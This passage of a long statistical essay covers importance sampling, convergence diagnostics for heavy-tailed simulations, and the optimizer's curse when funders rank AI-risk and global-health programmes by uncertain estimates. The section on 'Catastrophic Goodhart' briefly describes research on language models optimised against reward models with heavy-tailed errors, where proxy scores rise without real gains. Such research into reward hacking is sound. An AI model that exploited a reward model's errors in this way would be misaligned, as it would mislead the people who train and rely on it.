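| Standard deviation, plain sampling | 492 | 23,168 |
| Standard deviation, scaling sampler | 1.3 | 37 |
| Standard deviation, conditional sampler | 2.7 | 31 |

At α = 3, plain sampling would need 33,000 to 140,000 times as many draws to match the two importance samplers, which took about 20% longer to run. Nine out of ten plain sampling runs should contain no case from the worst 1 in 100,000.

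The results at α = 2 look almost as good, but the theory behind them holds only for α above 2. Both samplers make a large loss more likely without changing its tail index, so the variance of the estimated average is still infinite. A hundred repetitions are too few to show this. Making the variance finite would require drawing the large loss from a distribution with a lower tail index, as in the Pareto example with α = 1.2.

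These samplers are designed for sums, but many AI models have a more complicated structure. Deo and Murthy's method treats the model as a black box. It draws the inputs as usual, then stretches them, stretching the largest input in each draw the most. If the largest input is multiplied by 100, inputs of 9 and 99 become 90 and 9,900. The method then runs the model on the stretched inputs and calculates the weights from the original densities.

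Stretching works because the inputs that produce a 1 in 1,000 loss, when enlarged, often look like those that produce a 1 in a million loss. Deo and Murthy prove that the method is efficient for many light-tailed and heavy-tailed distributions, provided the model's output grows roughly as a power of its inputs when they are large. A future whose value grows with v³T⁴, where v is the speed of expansion, meets that condition if neither v nor T has an upper limit, but a model in which a new kind of danger appears only beyond some threshold may not.

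### How many draws a proposal needs

Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The Sample Size Required in Importance Sampling*, relate the number of draws to the distance between the proposal q and the target distribution p. They measure this distance by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average of ln(p(x)/q(x)) over values of x drawn from p. It is zero when the distributions are identical and grows as they move apart. If the divergence is D, importance sampling needs roughly

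n ≈ e^D

draws. With far fewer, the estimate is likely to be wrong for at least some quantities of interest. With far more, it is accurate for any quantity that does not itself vary too much under the target. The boundary is sharp on a logarithmic scale when ln(p/q) usually stays close to its average.

Suppose someone simulates 100 tosses of a fair coin in each draw and reweights the draws to represent a coin that lands heads 90% of the time. The divergence is 36.8, so this takes about 10^16 draws. A calculation based on the variance would give 3 × 10^21. Chatterjee and Diaconis argue that the variance often greatly overstates the number of draws needed, because it includes cases so rare that almost no simulation contains one.

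To estimate the probability of a rare event, the relevant target is the distribution of cases in which the event happens. The chance of at least 90 heads in 100 tosses of a fair coin is 1.5 × 10^(−17), so plain sampling would need about 7 × 10^16 draws to see it once. Using a coin that lands heads 90% of the time as the proposal, a relative error of 10% takes only about 500 draws. (The paper gives 10^45 and 10^28 draws for this example, but both figures come from a sign error in an approximation.)

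The theorem gives a rough order of magnitude for the number of draws needed. Owen calculates that turning it into a formal 95% guarantee would take 6.55 trillion times e^D draws. The theorem is also less precise when ln(p/q) varies widely. For plain sampling of the example programme's value at stake, the relevant divergence is σ²/2, or 4.5, which suggests about 90 draws. But ln(p/q) has a standard deviation of 3, so the true requirement could easily be 20 times higher. Calculating the requirement from the variance instead gives 810,000 draws for a 10% relative error. Half of that variance comes from values that together have a probability of less than 1 in a billion, and the estimate from a typical run of 810,000 draws is only a few percent too low.

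The theorem also explains why an estimator should change as few inputs as possible. For independent inputs the divergences add, so the required numbers of draws multiply. Moving a normally distributed input one standard deviation from where it should be adds 0.5 to the divergence. Doing this to 20 inputs requires about 22,000 draws, and to 50 inputs about 70 billion.

Analysts rarely know the divergence in advance, since calculating it requires detailed knowledge of the target. *Logarithmic Accuracy in Importance Sampling via Large Deviations* (2025) studies suboptimal proposals, because optimal ones are hard to construct, and suggests new ways to detect when a proposal performs badly.

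### Reusing the draws for other inputs

Importance sampling can also show how an estimate depends on the input distribution. After one simulation, an analyst can keep the model's outputs and recalculate only the weights for a different distribution. Owen calls this a what-if simulation, and it is valuable when the model is slow to run.

For the example programme, the estimator could draw about 600 values from the proposal designed for a log standard deviation of 3. They could then reweight the same draws to estimate the mean for log standard deviations of 2.5 and 3.5, with a relative error of 10% or less in each case. The estimated cost per life would be close to $88 for a log standard deviation of 2.5, $22 for 3 and $4.40 for 3.5.

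More draws would make all three figures more precise, but they wouldn't show which spread is right or provide any evidence about the tail. Of the draws from the original distribution, 24% have more than 8 billion lives at stake, roughly the number of people now alive, compared with 99% of draws from the proposal distribution. Nearly all of the computing therefore goes into futures whose probabilities the person making the estimate had to guess.

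## Checking whether the simulated average can be trusted

When no exact answer is available, an analyst has to judge from the draws whether their average has settled. For this purpose, most software reports a standard error, which is the standard deviation of the draws divided by √n, where n is the number of draws. With a heavy tail, the standard error is usually too small, and it can be zero when the estimate is badly wrong.

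### Why the standard error misleads

A sample's variance is always finite, and it misses the same extreme cases as the average. In a typical run of 10,000 draws of the example programme's value at stake, the largest draw is about 90 trillion lives, and the sample variance is about a fortieth of the true variance. The software reports a relative error of about 16%, but the true figure is 90%. The typical estimate is 77 billion lives, close to the true mean of 90 billion. Most of the unreported error comes from rare runs in which one enormous draw makes the average several times larger.

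Physicists have met this problem in simulations of interacting electrons. Wan and Zhang (2025), in *Addressing the Infinite Variance Problem in Fermionic Monte Carlo Simulations*, ran 50 independent simulations and kept 500,000 samples from each. The energy measurements had a tail index of about 1.5. The range within two standard errors of the average should miss the true energy in about 2 of the 50 runs, but it missed in 6. Chance alone would produce that many misses about 3% of the time.

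The standard error was still informative, because it shrinks at the same slow rate as the real error. Wan and Zhang corrected the intervals by simulating many averages from a stable distribution with the same tail index. The corrected interval ran from 3.90 standard errors below the average to 1.22 above it, and missed the true value in 2 runs. It is lopsided because the heavy tail was on the low-energy side, so a run without extreme draws gave an average that was too high. For a benefit with a heavy upper tail, the interval would extend further above the average than below it.

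This correction requires knowing the tail index. When the index is unknown, Wan and Zhang recommend a bootstrap whose resamples are much smaller than the original sample, but warn that it is unreliable when the original sample is small.

Importance sampling has the same weakness. Chatterjee and Diaconis consider the common rule of stopping once the estimated variance of the average falls below a chosen tolerance. They prove that, for any tolerance, there is a number of draws at which the rule will probably be met, and that this number is the same for every target distribution, every proposal and every quantity whose average square is at most 1. Since some problems need far more draws than others, the rule must be met too early on some of them. For a tolerance of 0.1, the proof shows that some number of draws below about 2 × 10^303 gives at least a 60% chance of meeting the rule. No one could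 run that many, so the theorem shows that the rule is flawed in principle but does not predict when it will fail.

Their demonstration needs only an ordinary number of draws. Each draw is the number of heads in 100 tosses of a fair coin, reweighted to represent a coin that lands heads 70% of the time. The goal is to estimate the average weight, which is exactly 1. Just over half of that average comes from draws with at least 70 heads, which a fair coin produces about once in 25,000 draws. A typical run of 1,000 draws gives an estimate of about 0.2 with a standard error of about 0.1, so the true answer is roughly eight standard errors away. A small estimated variance is therefore necessary but not sufficient for an accurate estimate.

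### A procedure for checking a run

Three checks give more information than the standard error:

1. Repeat the whole run with new random seeds, which are the starting values for the random number generator, and plot each run's average as the draws accumulate.
2. Compute the share of the total that comes from the largest draw.
3. Fit a generalized Pareto distribution to the largest draws and read its estimated tail shape, written k̂.

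With importance sampling, the estimator should apply all three to the weighted results.

### Repeating the run and plotting the mean

With a heavy tail, the running mean tends to drift in one direction and then jump when an extreme draw occurs. The jumps occur in different places when the seed changes. For the full simulation of the example programme, ten runs of 150,000 draws would typically give six positive estimates, two negative and two of zero, so the estimate from any single run is unreliable.

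The running variance is a useful addition to the plot. *Infinite Variance in Monte Carlo Sampling of Lattice Field Theories* (2022) states that the sample variance settles at the true variance if that is finite, and otherwise exceeds any given level infinitely often. The running variance grew erratically in Wan and Zhang's first five runs. But a very wide lognormal, whose variance is finite, looks the same in any run of practical length, so the plot cannot distinguish an infinite variance from a very large finite one.

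Whoever runs the simulation should also decide the number of draws before starting. *Extending Subsampling to Sequential Stopping* (Blanchet, Glynn and Yang, 2026) studies simulations that stop as soon as the confidence interval is narrow enough. When the target width is small, the stopping point is nearly predictable if the variance is finite, but if the variance is infinite, it remains random and depends on the same draws as the average. A run with no extreme draws therefore looks precise and stops early, while its average is still too low. The paper's remedy is to run many shorter stopping experiments during the main run and use their results to set the width of the final interval.

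### Mean welfare in a climate model

Anthoff and Tol (2010), in *Climate Policy under Fat-Tailed Risk*, turned the plot of the running mean into a formal test of Weitzman's dismal theorem. They used FUND, a model of the economy and the climate with almost 900 uncertain parameters. They ran it 10,000 times and calculated mean welfare over the first 1,000 runs, the first 1,001 and so on. The mean was still drifting up and down after 9,000 runs.

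They then applied the augmented Dickey-Fuller test, which economists use to check whether a series wanders without returning to a fixed level. The test assumes that it does, and a p-value below 5% would count as evidence against this. The p-value was 10.4% without any climate policy, 6.2% with an initial carbon tax of $50 per tonne, and 7.5% with one of $500. No tax they tried brought it below 5%. They concluded that mean welfare did not converge, as Weitzman's theorem predicts.

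That conclusion is stronger than the test supports, because failing to reject an assumption is weak evidence that it is true. Successive running means also share nearly all their draws, so they drift slowly even when the variance is finite. In their 2021 paper, Anthoff and Tol acknowledged that the test was designed for a different purpose and replaced it with estimates of the tail index.

This time they ran three climate models 100,000 times each and examined the social cost of carbon, the damage from one more tonne of emissions. For FUND, the Hill estimator gave a tail index of about 0.6 when the model discounted future welfare by 1% a year, which implies an infinite mean. At 3% a year it gave 3.5, but two other estimators gave 1.4 for the same runs. At the 1% rate, the index was below 1 only when the fit used no more than the largest 0.5% of runs. The earlier warning about FUND therefore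 holds at low discount rates, and an analyst who tested the model at a single rate could have missed it.

### The share of the largest draw

Chatterjee and Diaconis propose dividing the largest weight by the sum of all the weights, averaging this share over repeated runs, and accepting the number of draws once the average is below a threshold such as 1%. In their coin example, the share correctly showed that small samples had not converged, while the estimated standard error was misleading and unstable.

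The same calculation works for any positive quantity. If some results are negative, the calculation should use their absolute values, since otherwise successes and backfires can cancel in the total. In a typical run of 10,000 draws of the example programme's value at stake, the largest draw makes up about 12% of the total. For a Pareto distribution with α = 1.2, the largest of a million draws typically makes up a little under 2% of the total, and it takes about 30 million draws to bring that share below 1%.

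One run is not enough for this check, because the share varies a lot from run to run even in large samples. *Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling* (Vehtari, Simpson and colleagues, 2024) gives this as a reason to prefer its own diagnostic, k̂, which uses many of the largest draws instead of one.

### Reading the tail shape

The fit uses the largest 20% of the draws or the largest 3√n, whichever is fewer. For 10,000 draws that is 300, and for a million it is 3,000. If the results have two tails, the estimator fits both and takes the larger k̂.

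| Estimated shape k̂ | Tail index α | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Above 2 | The variance is finite and the ordinary standard error is usable |
| 0.5 to 0.7 | 1.4 to 2 | The variance is infinite, but a smoothed average and its standard error are reliable |
| 0.7 to 1 | 1 to 1.4 | The mean is finite, but the error is large and hard to measure |
| 1 or more | 1 or less | There is no finite mean to estimate |

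Vehtari and colleagues also give a rule of thumb for the minimum number of draws:

n = 10^(1/(1−k))

The rule agrees with the earlier formula, q^(1−k), for the share of a Pareto mean that comes from the top fraction q of outcomes. Setting q to 1/n and the share to 10% gives the same minimum n, so at that sample size about a tenth of the mean still comes from outcomes so rare that only one is expected in the whole sample. The minimum is 100 draws at k = 0.5, about 2,200 at 0.7, a million at 5/6 (α = 1.2) and 10 billion at 0.9. For samples smaller than about 2,000, the rule also lowers the highest acceptable k̂, to 0.67 for 1,000 draws and 0.5 for 100.

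The documentation for the posterior package from Stan, a statistical software project, includes a test of these rules on distributions with known tails. The test takes 4,000 draws from a normal distribution and converts each to the value at the same percentile of a Student t distribution with 3, 2.5, 2, 1.5 or 1 degrees of freedom. The tail index of a t distribution equals its degrees of freedom, so the true values of k are 0.33, 0.40, 0.50, 0.67 and 1. The estimates were 0.33, 0.41, 0.52, 0.69 and 1.0.

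The usual convergence checks looked good for all five distributions, even the last, which has no mean. The software still reported an average of 0.33 for it, with a standard error of 1.5. One measure of how much information the draws contain rose as the tail became heavier. The rule for the minimum sample size was more informative. The required minimum was 31 draws with 3 degrees of freedom, 116 with 2 and about 1,700 with 1.5, while no number was enough with 1. The documentation also repeats the example with only 400 draws. In that run, k̂ for 1.5 degrees of freedom was 0.64, above the limit of 0.62 for a sample of that size, and the rule gave a minimum of about 560 draws.

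These estimates were unusually close to the true values. With 300 draws in the tail and k near 1, the standard error of k̂ is about 0.12, so a single k̂ of 0.65 does not show that k is below 0.7.

### A finite variance can still fail

The tail shape is also useful when theory guarantees a finite variance. Vehtari and colleagues sampled from a Student t distribution to represent a normal one, which puts an upper limit on every weight. The method worked well with one input. With 1,024 inputs, the limit was about 2 × 10^77, far above any weight among their 10,000 draws. The estimates then behaved as if the variance were infinite, and the k̂ diagnostic detected this.

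It gives a similar warning about the example programme's lognormal value at stake, which has a true k of zero but looks like a power law in short runs. The table compares plain sampling with the proposal that raises the log-mean by 6.

| Typical run of 10,000 draws | Plain sampling | Importance sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Relative error that the software reports | 16% | 1.3% |
| True relative error | 90% | 1.3% |
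| Share of the total from the largest draw | 12% | 0.3% |
| Estimated tail shape k̂ | about 1 | about 0.25 |

Adding more plain draws helps slowly, and k̂ would still be about 0.8 after 810,000 of them. The proposal that was centred correctly but too narrow, with a log standard deviation of 2, has infinite variance but a true k of only 0.56. Its average is much easier to estimate than that of plain sampling, even though plain sampling has finite variance.

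### Pareto smoothing

When k̂ is between 0.5 and 0.7, smoothing the tail can improve the average. Smoothing replaces the largest draws with evenly spaced quantiles of the fitted Pareto distribution. If the fit uses 300 draws, the smallest of them becomes the 1/600 quantile, the next becomes the 3/600 quantile, and so on. No replacement can exceed the largest original draw. After smoothing, a single extreme value has much less influence, and the variance of the average is finite. Vehtari and colleagues' paper smooths only the importance weights, but the posterior package can smooth any set of draws.

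The smoothed average is biased because it leaves out whatever lies beyond the largest draw, so an estimate of a benefit with a heavy upper tail will usually be too low. When k is below 0.7, this bias is small compared with the random error. Above 0.7, it becomes the larger part of the error, and the standard error does not include it. Vehtari and colleagues checked the threshold on 105 statistical models of protein levels in tumours, using a slower method to compute the true errors. The reported errors were accurate when k̂ was below 0.7 and too small when it was above.

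In the Stan example with 1.5 degrees of freedom, smoothing changed the average from 0.09 to 0.12 and the standard error from 0.13 to 0.10. The true mean was zero, so smoothing moved the average slightly farther from it in this run, though still well within the margin of error. With 1 degree of freedom, smoothing changed the average from 0.33 to 0.97, and neither number is meaningful. For a value at stake with α = 1.2, k is 0.83, and smoothing can't replace a better proposal or an exact formula.

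### When the decisive case is never drawn

These checks examine only the draws that the simulation made, so none of them can detect an important case that is missing. Chatterjee and Diaconis give an example in which their own diagnostic fails. Suppose the target distribution covers the whole numbers from 1 to a million, with slightly more than half of the probability on the last number and the rest divided equally among the others. The proposal draws every number equally often. The weight is then 1/2 for every number except the last, which has a weight of about 500,000, and the average weight is 1.

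A run of 1,000 draws has a 99.9% chance of missing the last number. If it does, every weight is exactly 1/2, so the estimate is 0.5 and the standard error is zero. The running mean is flat, and new seeds almost always give the same answer. The largest draw supplies 0.1% of the total, and there is no tail to fit. Vehtari and colleagues accept that k̂ could also be misleading in such a case, but write that they have not seen this in any of their simulations or applications, except in very small samples.

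A simulation of an AI risk intervention can easily miss every case in which the intervention decides the outcome. This happens in 22% of 150,000-draw runs for the example programme, and the estimate and its standard error are then both zero. Even when one or two draws are decisive, the tail fit would use about 1,160 draws, nearly all of them zeros, and k̂ would be meaningless. Repeating the run exposes the problem here, because ten runs would almost never all miss. But if the programme's chance of deciding the outcome were one in a billion, all ten runs would give zero 99.8% of the time.

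Extreme cases can also be missing from the data that a simulation draws its inputs from, and drawing more often from the same data cannot supply them. *Propagation of Input Tail Uncertainty in Rare-Event Estimation* (2024) describes simulations that draw their inputs from a finite set of observations. When the inputs were heavy-tailed, these simulations greatly underestimated the probability of a rare event. In two of the heavy-tailed cases, more than three quarters of the estimates were close to zero even with 100 million observations.

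The best protection is knowledge that does not come from the draws. Whoever wrote the simulation usually knows roughly how likely the intervention is to matter, and can multiply that probability by the number of draws to check that the expected number of decisive draws is at least a hundred or so. They can also force the simulation to produce a success and a backfire at each extreme of the value at stake, to see which combinations would change the average. Finally, they can test the simulation on a simplified version of the problem with a known answer. If it cannot recover 450,000 lives for the example programme, its answer to a harder version should not be trusted.

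### What a published estimate should report

Anthoff and Tol recommend that analysts routinely test the tail of a model's results before anyone uses them to guide policy, and that policymakers disregard an average if the tests indicate that it does not exist. A reader of an AI risk estimate can make the same judgement if the publication includes:

- the number of draws, and how many of them contained a success or a backfire;
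- which quantities the model simulated, which it calculated exactly and which it fixed at a single value;
- the averages from at least ten runs with different seeds, or a plot of their running means;
- the Monte Carlo error and the method used to calculate it, including any smoothing or truncation;
- the share of the total from the largest draw, and from the top 1% and 0.1% of draws;
- k̂ for each tail, with the number of draws used in the fit;
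- every upper limit and time horizon, with the average recalculated after making each one ten times larger and ten times smaller;
- the range of averages that other plausible inputs would give, stated separately from the Monte Carlo error;
- the code and the seeds, so that someone else can repeat the run.

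## Ranking interventions by uncertain estimates

A funder usually compares many estimates and supports the programmes that look best. Programmes reach the top of a ranking partly because they are good and partly because their estimates are too high. The top programme's estimate is therefore too high on average, even if every simulation has converged and each estimate is unbiased on its own.

### The optimizer's curse

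*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) illustrates this with three options that all have a true value of zero. Each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so someone who picks that option overestimates its value by 0.85 on average. With 10 such options the average overestimate is 1.54 standard deviations, and with 100 it is 2.51.

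The overestimate is smaller when the options' true values are further apart, because the option with the highest estimate is then more likely to be the best one. In *Correction to: "The Optimizer's Curse"*, Smith and Winkler (2007) report that a simulation error had led them to understate the overestimate that remains. If the true values are one standard deviation apart, the best option is chosen 73% of the time and the chosen option's estimate is 0.54 too high on average, rather than the 0.22 they first published. At two standard deviations apart, the best option is chosen 92% of the time and the average overestimate is 0.21.

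The blog post *The optimizer's curse* (2026) stresses that the curse is excessive optimism about the chosen option, and that the choice itself may be sound. Picking the highest estimate is still the best policy if all the estimates are equally reliable, but the choice suffers when some are less reliable. In *The best cause will disappoint you*, the blogger titotal simulated 30 charities whose true effects had a standard deviation of 100 lives per million dollars. Half were well studied, with errors of about 50 lives, and half were speculative, with errors of about 200. A speculative charity ranked first 93% of the time, and choosing the top-ranked charity was wrong in about 70% of runs. Ignoring the speculative charities would have saved nearly twice as many lives.

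### Heavy-tailed errors

Suppose 100 programmes are equally good, and each estimate is the true value multiplied by a lognormal error with a median of 1 and a log standard deviation of 3. The largest of 100 normal draws is typically 2.46 standard deviations above the mean, so the top estimate is typically e^(3 × 2.46), or about 1,600, times the true value.

These errors have a mean of 90, so they bias the estimates upward. Dividing every estimate by 90 removes the bias, but the top estimate is still typically 18 times too high. On average it is 68 times too high, because in a few rankings its error is enormous.

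Errors that all the programmes share affect the ranking less. Estimates for AI programmes often use the same value at stake, so a mistake in that number raises or lowers them all together and leaves their order unchanged. But suppose each programme's estimate also depends on two judgements of its own, such as how much of the risk it addresses and whether developers will adopt its results, and each judgement is uncertain by a factor of ten either way. Among 100 equally valuable programmes, the one with the highest estimate is then typically overestimated by a factor of about 130, even if everyone knows the value at stake. When AI programmes are compared with malaria nets, the error in the value at stake also matters.

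### Shrinking an estimate towards a prior

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with a prior, which is what the funder would believe about the programme before seeing the estimate. For normal distributions, the adjusted estimate is

w × estimate + (1 − w) × prior mean, where w = 1 ÷ (1 + (spread of errors ÷ spread of true values)²)

In titotal's simulation, w is 0.8 for well-studied charities and 0.2 for speculative ones. With a prior mean of zero, an estimate of 250 lives becomes 200 for a well-studied charity and 50 for a speculative one. After this adjustment, the chosen charity was a well-studied one 90% of the time, and the choice was correct 75% of the time.

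When errors multiply the true value, the same formula applies to logarithms. Suppose the log standard deviation is 1 for true effectiveness and 3 for the errors, so w is 0.1. If a programme's estimate is 1,000 times the typical value, the posterior median of its true effectiveness is 1,000^0.1, or about twice the typical value. The posterior distribution is lognormal with a log standard deviation of 0.95, so its mean, the figure to rank by, is 3.1 times the typical value.

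A well-studied programme with an error of 0.5 and an estimate of 10 times the typical value has an adjusted mean of 7.0, so it should rank above the speculative programme with an estimate of 1,000. The speculative estimate would have to reach about three million for the two to rank equally.

The result depends heavily on the spread of true effectiveness, which nobody observes directly:

| Log standard deviation of true effectiveness | Weight on the estimate (w) | Adjusted median for an estimate of 1,000 | Adjusted mean |
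|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.03 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 2.0 | 3.1 |
| 2 | 0.31 | 8.4 | 33 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 32 | 300 |

As titotal points out, evaluators see only estimates, which combine true differences with errors, so it is hard to tell how much of the variation comes from each. Extra scrutiny of the leading candidates may also have removed some of their errors already, in which case the full adjustment would be too large.

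If the adjusted means are correct, choosing the highest creates no further bias, however many programmes the funder compares. Shrinking a considered belief a second time would therefore be a mistake. The example programme's lognormal value at stake represents such a belief, so its mean needs no adjustment, though it would need one if the same distribution came from a calculation that the funder only half trusted.

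### Selecting for errors

Shrinkage assumes that a higher estimate is at least weak evidence of a better programme. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, show that this evidence can disappear. They were studying language models that developers train to produce answers with high scores from a reward model, a program that predicts human approval. The score is the true quality of the answer plus an error. One of their theorems concerns selection in general, and it applies to any estimate of the form V + X, where V is the true value and X is the error. It assumes that:

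- V and X are independent, and V has a finite mean.
- X is subexponential, the formal name for tails in which one big jump explains a very large sum. Pareto and lognormal distributions qualify.
- V has a sufficiently lighter tail than X. For some p above 1, t^p × P(V > t) ÷ P(X > t) must approach zero as t grows.

The average of V among cases where V + X is at least t therefore approaches the overall average of V as t rises. Someone who accepts only extremely high estimates does no better, on average, than someone who chooses at random.

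The proof asks which values of V could lie behind a total above t. It divides them into four ranges, using a cut-off h that grows slowly with t:

1. If V is below −h, the error must exceed t + h. Values of V this low are too rare to affect the average.
2. If V is between −h and h, the error must do nearly all the work. The tail of X is so flat that the error is almost equally likely to be large enough for any V in this range, so a high total gives almost no information about V.
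3. If V is between h and t − h, both V and X must be fairly large. This is much less likely than one enormous error.
4. If V is above t − h, the true value explains the total. Because V has the lighter tail, this becomes so rare that its contribution to the average vanishes.

Almost all of the average comes from the second range. For example, a programme worth 10 needs an error of 990 to reach a total of 1,000, while one worth zero needs an error of 1,000. If the error has a tail index (α) of 2, the programme worth 10 is only 2% more likely to reach that total. If the error instead followed an exponential distribution with a mean of 1, it would be 22,000 times as likely.

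Conversely, Kwa and colleagues prove that the average true value grows without limit as the threshold rises if the errors are independent and have tails about as light as a normal distribution's, and V has no upper limit.

They tested both results by drawing up to 65,536 random cases and selecting the one with the highest total. With normal errors, the selected case's true value kept rising as the number of cases grew. With lognormal or Student t errors, it rose at first and then fell, and in most combinations the fall began after about 100 to 1,000 cases. Denrell, Liu and Le Mens describe a similar rise and fall in the average skill of those who survive selection in *When More Selection is Worse*.

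One of the combinations Kwa and colleagues tested does not meet the theorem's conditions. It pairs lognormal errors with true values from a Student t distribution, whose tail is eventually heavier. In theory, stronger selection should at some point begin to raise the true value of the selected options again, but that value was still falling within the range they tested. For a funder comparing a few hundred programmes, the extremes likely in a sample of that size matter more than the mathematical limit.

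### Do errors in cost-effectiveness meet the conditions?

The theorem applies to errors that an estimator adds to the true value. For instance, a spreadsheet might add a speculative long-term benefit unrelated to what the programme achieves. Suppose true values and added errors are both lognormal with a median of 1, and their log standard deviations are 1 and 3 respectively. Programmes with estimates above 10 are then about 40% better than average, those with estimates above 100 are only about 2% better, and those with estimates above 1,000 are less than 1% better.

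Most errors in AI risk estimates multiply the true value instead, because the estimate is a product of uncertain factors. The same percentage error is then larger in absolute terms for a better programme, so the error and the true value are not independent. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. If the errors are lognormal, their logarithms are normal, and the converse theorem applies. Selecting for higher estimates then always helps, but the expected true value can rise much more slowly than the estimate. If the logarithm of the estimate has a weight of 0.1, an estimate a million times higher indicates a programme only four times as good.

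If the multiplying error has a power-law tail, its logarithm has an exponential tail, which neither theorem covers. With a tail index of 1.2 and true values as above, the average true value of the selected programmes levels off at 3.3 times the average for all programmes, however high the estimates go. The full theorem therefore does not apply to most cost-effectiveness estimates, but the gain from selecting programmes with high estimates may still be small.

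Selecting the programmes with the highest estimates can fail even when errors are light-tailed, if the errors are larger for some programmes than for others. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which true values follow a standard normal distribution. Estimates are exact for true values outside the range from −1 to 1, and have errors with a standard deviation of 2 inside it. Nearly all very high estimates then belong to ordinary programmes rather than outstanding ones. As the selection threshold rises, the average true value of the selected programmes approaches 1, the top of the unreliable range, not 0 as the paper states. A commenter on *The Optimizer's Curse and Wrong-Way Reductions* raised a related worry about comparing causes, since people are much less certain about the value of AI safety research than about the short-term benefits of giving cash to poor households.

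### When the top estimate deserves trust

If true effectiveness has the heavier tail, an extreme estimate is probably real. Suppose that errors are additive and independent with a tail index of 1.5, and that true values also follow a power law:

- If the true values have a tail index between 1 and 1.5, almost every very high estimate belongs to a programme that really is exceptional.
- If their index is between 1.5 and 2.5, almost every very high estimate is an error, but the rare exceptional programmes are so valuable that the average true value still rises with the estimate.
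- If their index is above 2.5, the theorem applies and the average gain disappears.

The best data on true effects come from websites. *Empirical Bayes Estimation of Treatment Effects with Many A/B Tests* (Azevedo, Deng and colleagues, 2019) describes experiments on Microsoft's Bing search engine, in which random groups of users see different versions of a page. It estimates the tail index of the true effects at 1.31, which implies infinite variance. The errors are close to normal because a typical test has 20 million users.

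With these tails, modest results should shrink a lot and extreme ones only slightly. Azevedo and colleagues' figures imply that an estimated improvement of 0.054% should shrink to 0.01%, while one of 0.081% should shrink to 0.05%. An estimate of 0.15% would shrink to about 0.14%, whereas a normal prior with a similar variance would wrongly cut it to 0.06%.

Evidence from other fields also points to large differences in results. Daniel and Todd report in *How much does performance differ between people?* that the top 0.5% of companies funded by the start-up investor Y Combinator account for more than two thirds of their total market value. But market values partly reflect luck, so they do not show how much the companies' prospects differed when the investor chose them.

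This evidence does not settle whether true effects or estimation errors have the heavier tail for AI risk interventions. The true effects may vary as widely as those of start-ups, but the estimates are far less precise than a test on 20 million people. When the inputs are guesses that span orders of magnitude, a funder should presume that an extreme estimate is mostly error until independent evidence supports it.

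Funders could collect some of that evidence themselves. Azevedo and colleagues describe a method that randomly splits each experiment in two and uses the result of one half to predict the other. Similarly, two teams could estimate the same 100 programmes without consulting each other. If the log standard deviation were 1 for true effectiveness and 3 for each team's errors, the correlation between the logarithms of their estimates would be only 0.1. If it were 3 for true effectiveness and 1 for the errors, the correlation would be 0.9. Mistaken assumptions shared by both teams would raise the correlation, so a high correlation would be weaker evidence of small errors than a low one would be of large errors.

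### GiveWell and the 20th percentile

GiveWell, which evaluates charities mainly in global health, has publicly debated the optimizer's curse. In *GiveWell's Uncertainty Problem*, Haber (2022) argues that funding every programme whose best-guess cost-effectiveness passes a threshold favours uncertain programmes and leads to worse choices. Haber proposes simulating the uncertainty in each estimate and basing funding decisions on a lower bound, such as the 20th percentile. The essay shared first prize in GiveWell's contest for critiques of its work.

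One commenter replied that Haber's demonstration assumed that true effectiveness is normally distributed, which puts many programmes close together. With a lognormal distribution, the gaps between the best programmes could be too large for ordinary errors to reverse. Haber answered that the normal distribution was only for illustration, and that the proposed rule is insensitive to the right tail. The commenter's argument also requires the errors to have lighter tails than the true values.

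GiveWell's *How We Plan to Approach Uncertainty in Our Cost-Effectiveness Models* (2023) rejects the percentile rule because its researchers already adjust the inputs. A trial found that childhood deworming raised adult income by 10%, but GiveWell counts only 13% of that effect. Nobody has replicated the result, and it seems implausibly large given the smaller effects on outcomes such as schooling. GiveWell barely discounts the evidence for seasonal malaria drugs. Also ranking by a lower percentile would penalise deworming twice for the same weakness.

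Instead of adjusting inputs, GiveWell could shrink its final cost-effectiveness estimate for each programme towards a prior. *Why GiveWell should use complete uncertainty quantification* presents adjusting the final figure as one use for a full account of the uncertainty. GiveWell prefers to adjust inputs because its researchers find it easier to judge a plausible effect of deworming on income than a plausible cost-effectiveness for a whole programme. It also thinks mistakes would be harder to notice if the inputs no longer represented anyone's beliefs.

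This approach fails when researchers put noisy data into the model without adjusting it, and GiveWell found that it had sometimes done this. To allow for mosquitoes' resistance to insecticide, it had reduced the estimated benefit of treated bed nets by 59% in Chad but only 14% in neighbouring Nigeria. These figures were simple averages of test results, which in many countries ranged from 0% to 100%. GiveWell concluded that it might be giving Chad too little money, and planned to adjust such estimates towards a regional average or use an outside model.

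GiveWell also planned to publish the 25th and 75th percentiles of its results but to keep ranking programmes by its best guess. An illustrative model estimated the value of bed nets in Uganda at 18 times that of cash transfers, with a range from 7 to 27. Alex Cohen, a GiveWell researcher, later wrote on a forum that GiveWell had not yet added these ranges for final cost-effectiveness and still did not plan to base decisions on them.

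In titotal's view, GiveWell may still favour uncertain programmes because it assesses each one separately and doesn't account for the effect of choosing among them. This concern is justified only if GiveWell's adjustments are too small, since correct adjustments would already account for that effect. GiveWell accepts that it can't check whether the adjustments are large enough for most inputs, because it never observes their true values.

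The percentile rule can also penalise very wide uncertainty too little, because it uses a fixed formula, while the right penalty depends on how much programmes really differ. If an analyst treats the earlier estimates of 1,000 (log standard deviation 3) and 10 (log standard deviation 0.5) as medians, their 20th percentiles are 80 and 6.6, so the speculative programme still ranks first. After shrinkage towards the prior, the estimates are 3.1 for the speculative programme and 7.0 for the other, which reverses the ranking.

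Haber's rule can also be far too harsh on interventions that rarely matter. The example programme almost never decides the outcome, so the 20th percentile of lives it saves is zero. If the analyst first averages over whether the programme succeeds, leaving only the value at stake uncertain, the 20th percentile is 400 lives, or $25,000 per life. The programme's rank would therefore depend on which uncertainties the analyst averages out before taking the percentile.

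## Choosing what to fund when averages are unreliable

Ranking by a low percentile is one way to avoid relying on the mean. A funder could also cap the value at stake in the estimate, ignore very small probabilities, give harm extra weight or require a minimum chance of success. Or they could maximize expected value and accept the implications. The table applies these rules to the example programme and to a version that never backfires.

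| Rule | Example programme | Without backfire |
|---|---|---|
| Maximize expected value | 450,000 lives saved | 900,000 saved |
| Limit the value at stake to 8 billion lives | 14,500 saved | 29,000 saved |
| Ignore events rarer than 1 in 10,000 | no effect | no effect |
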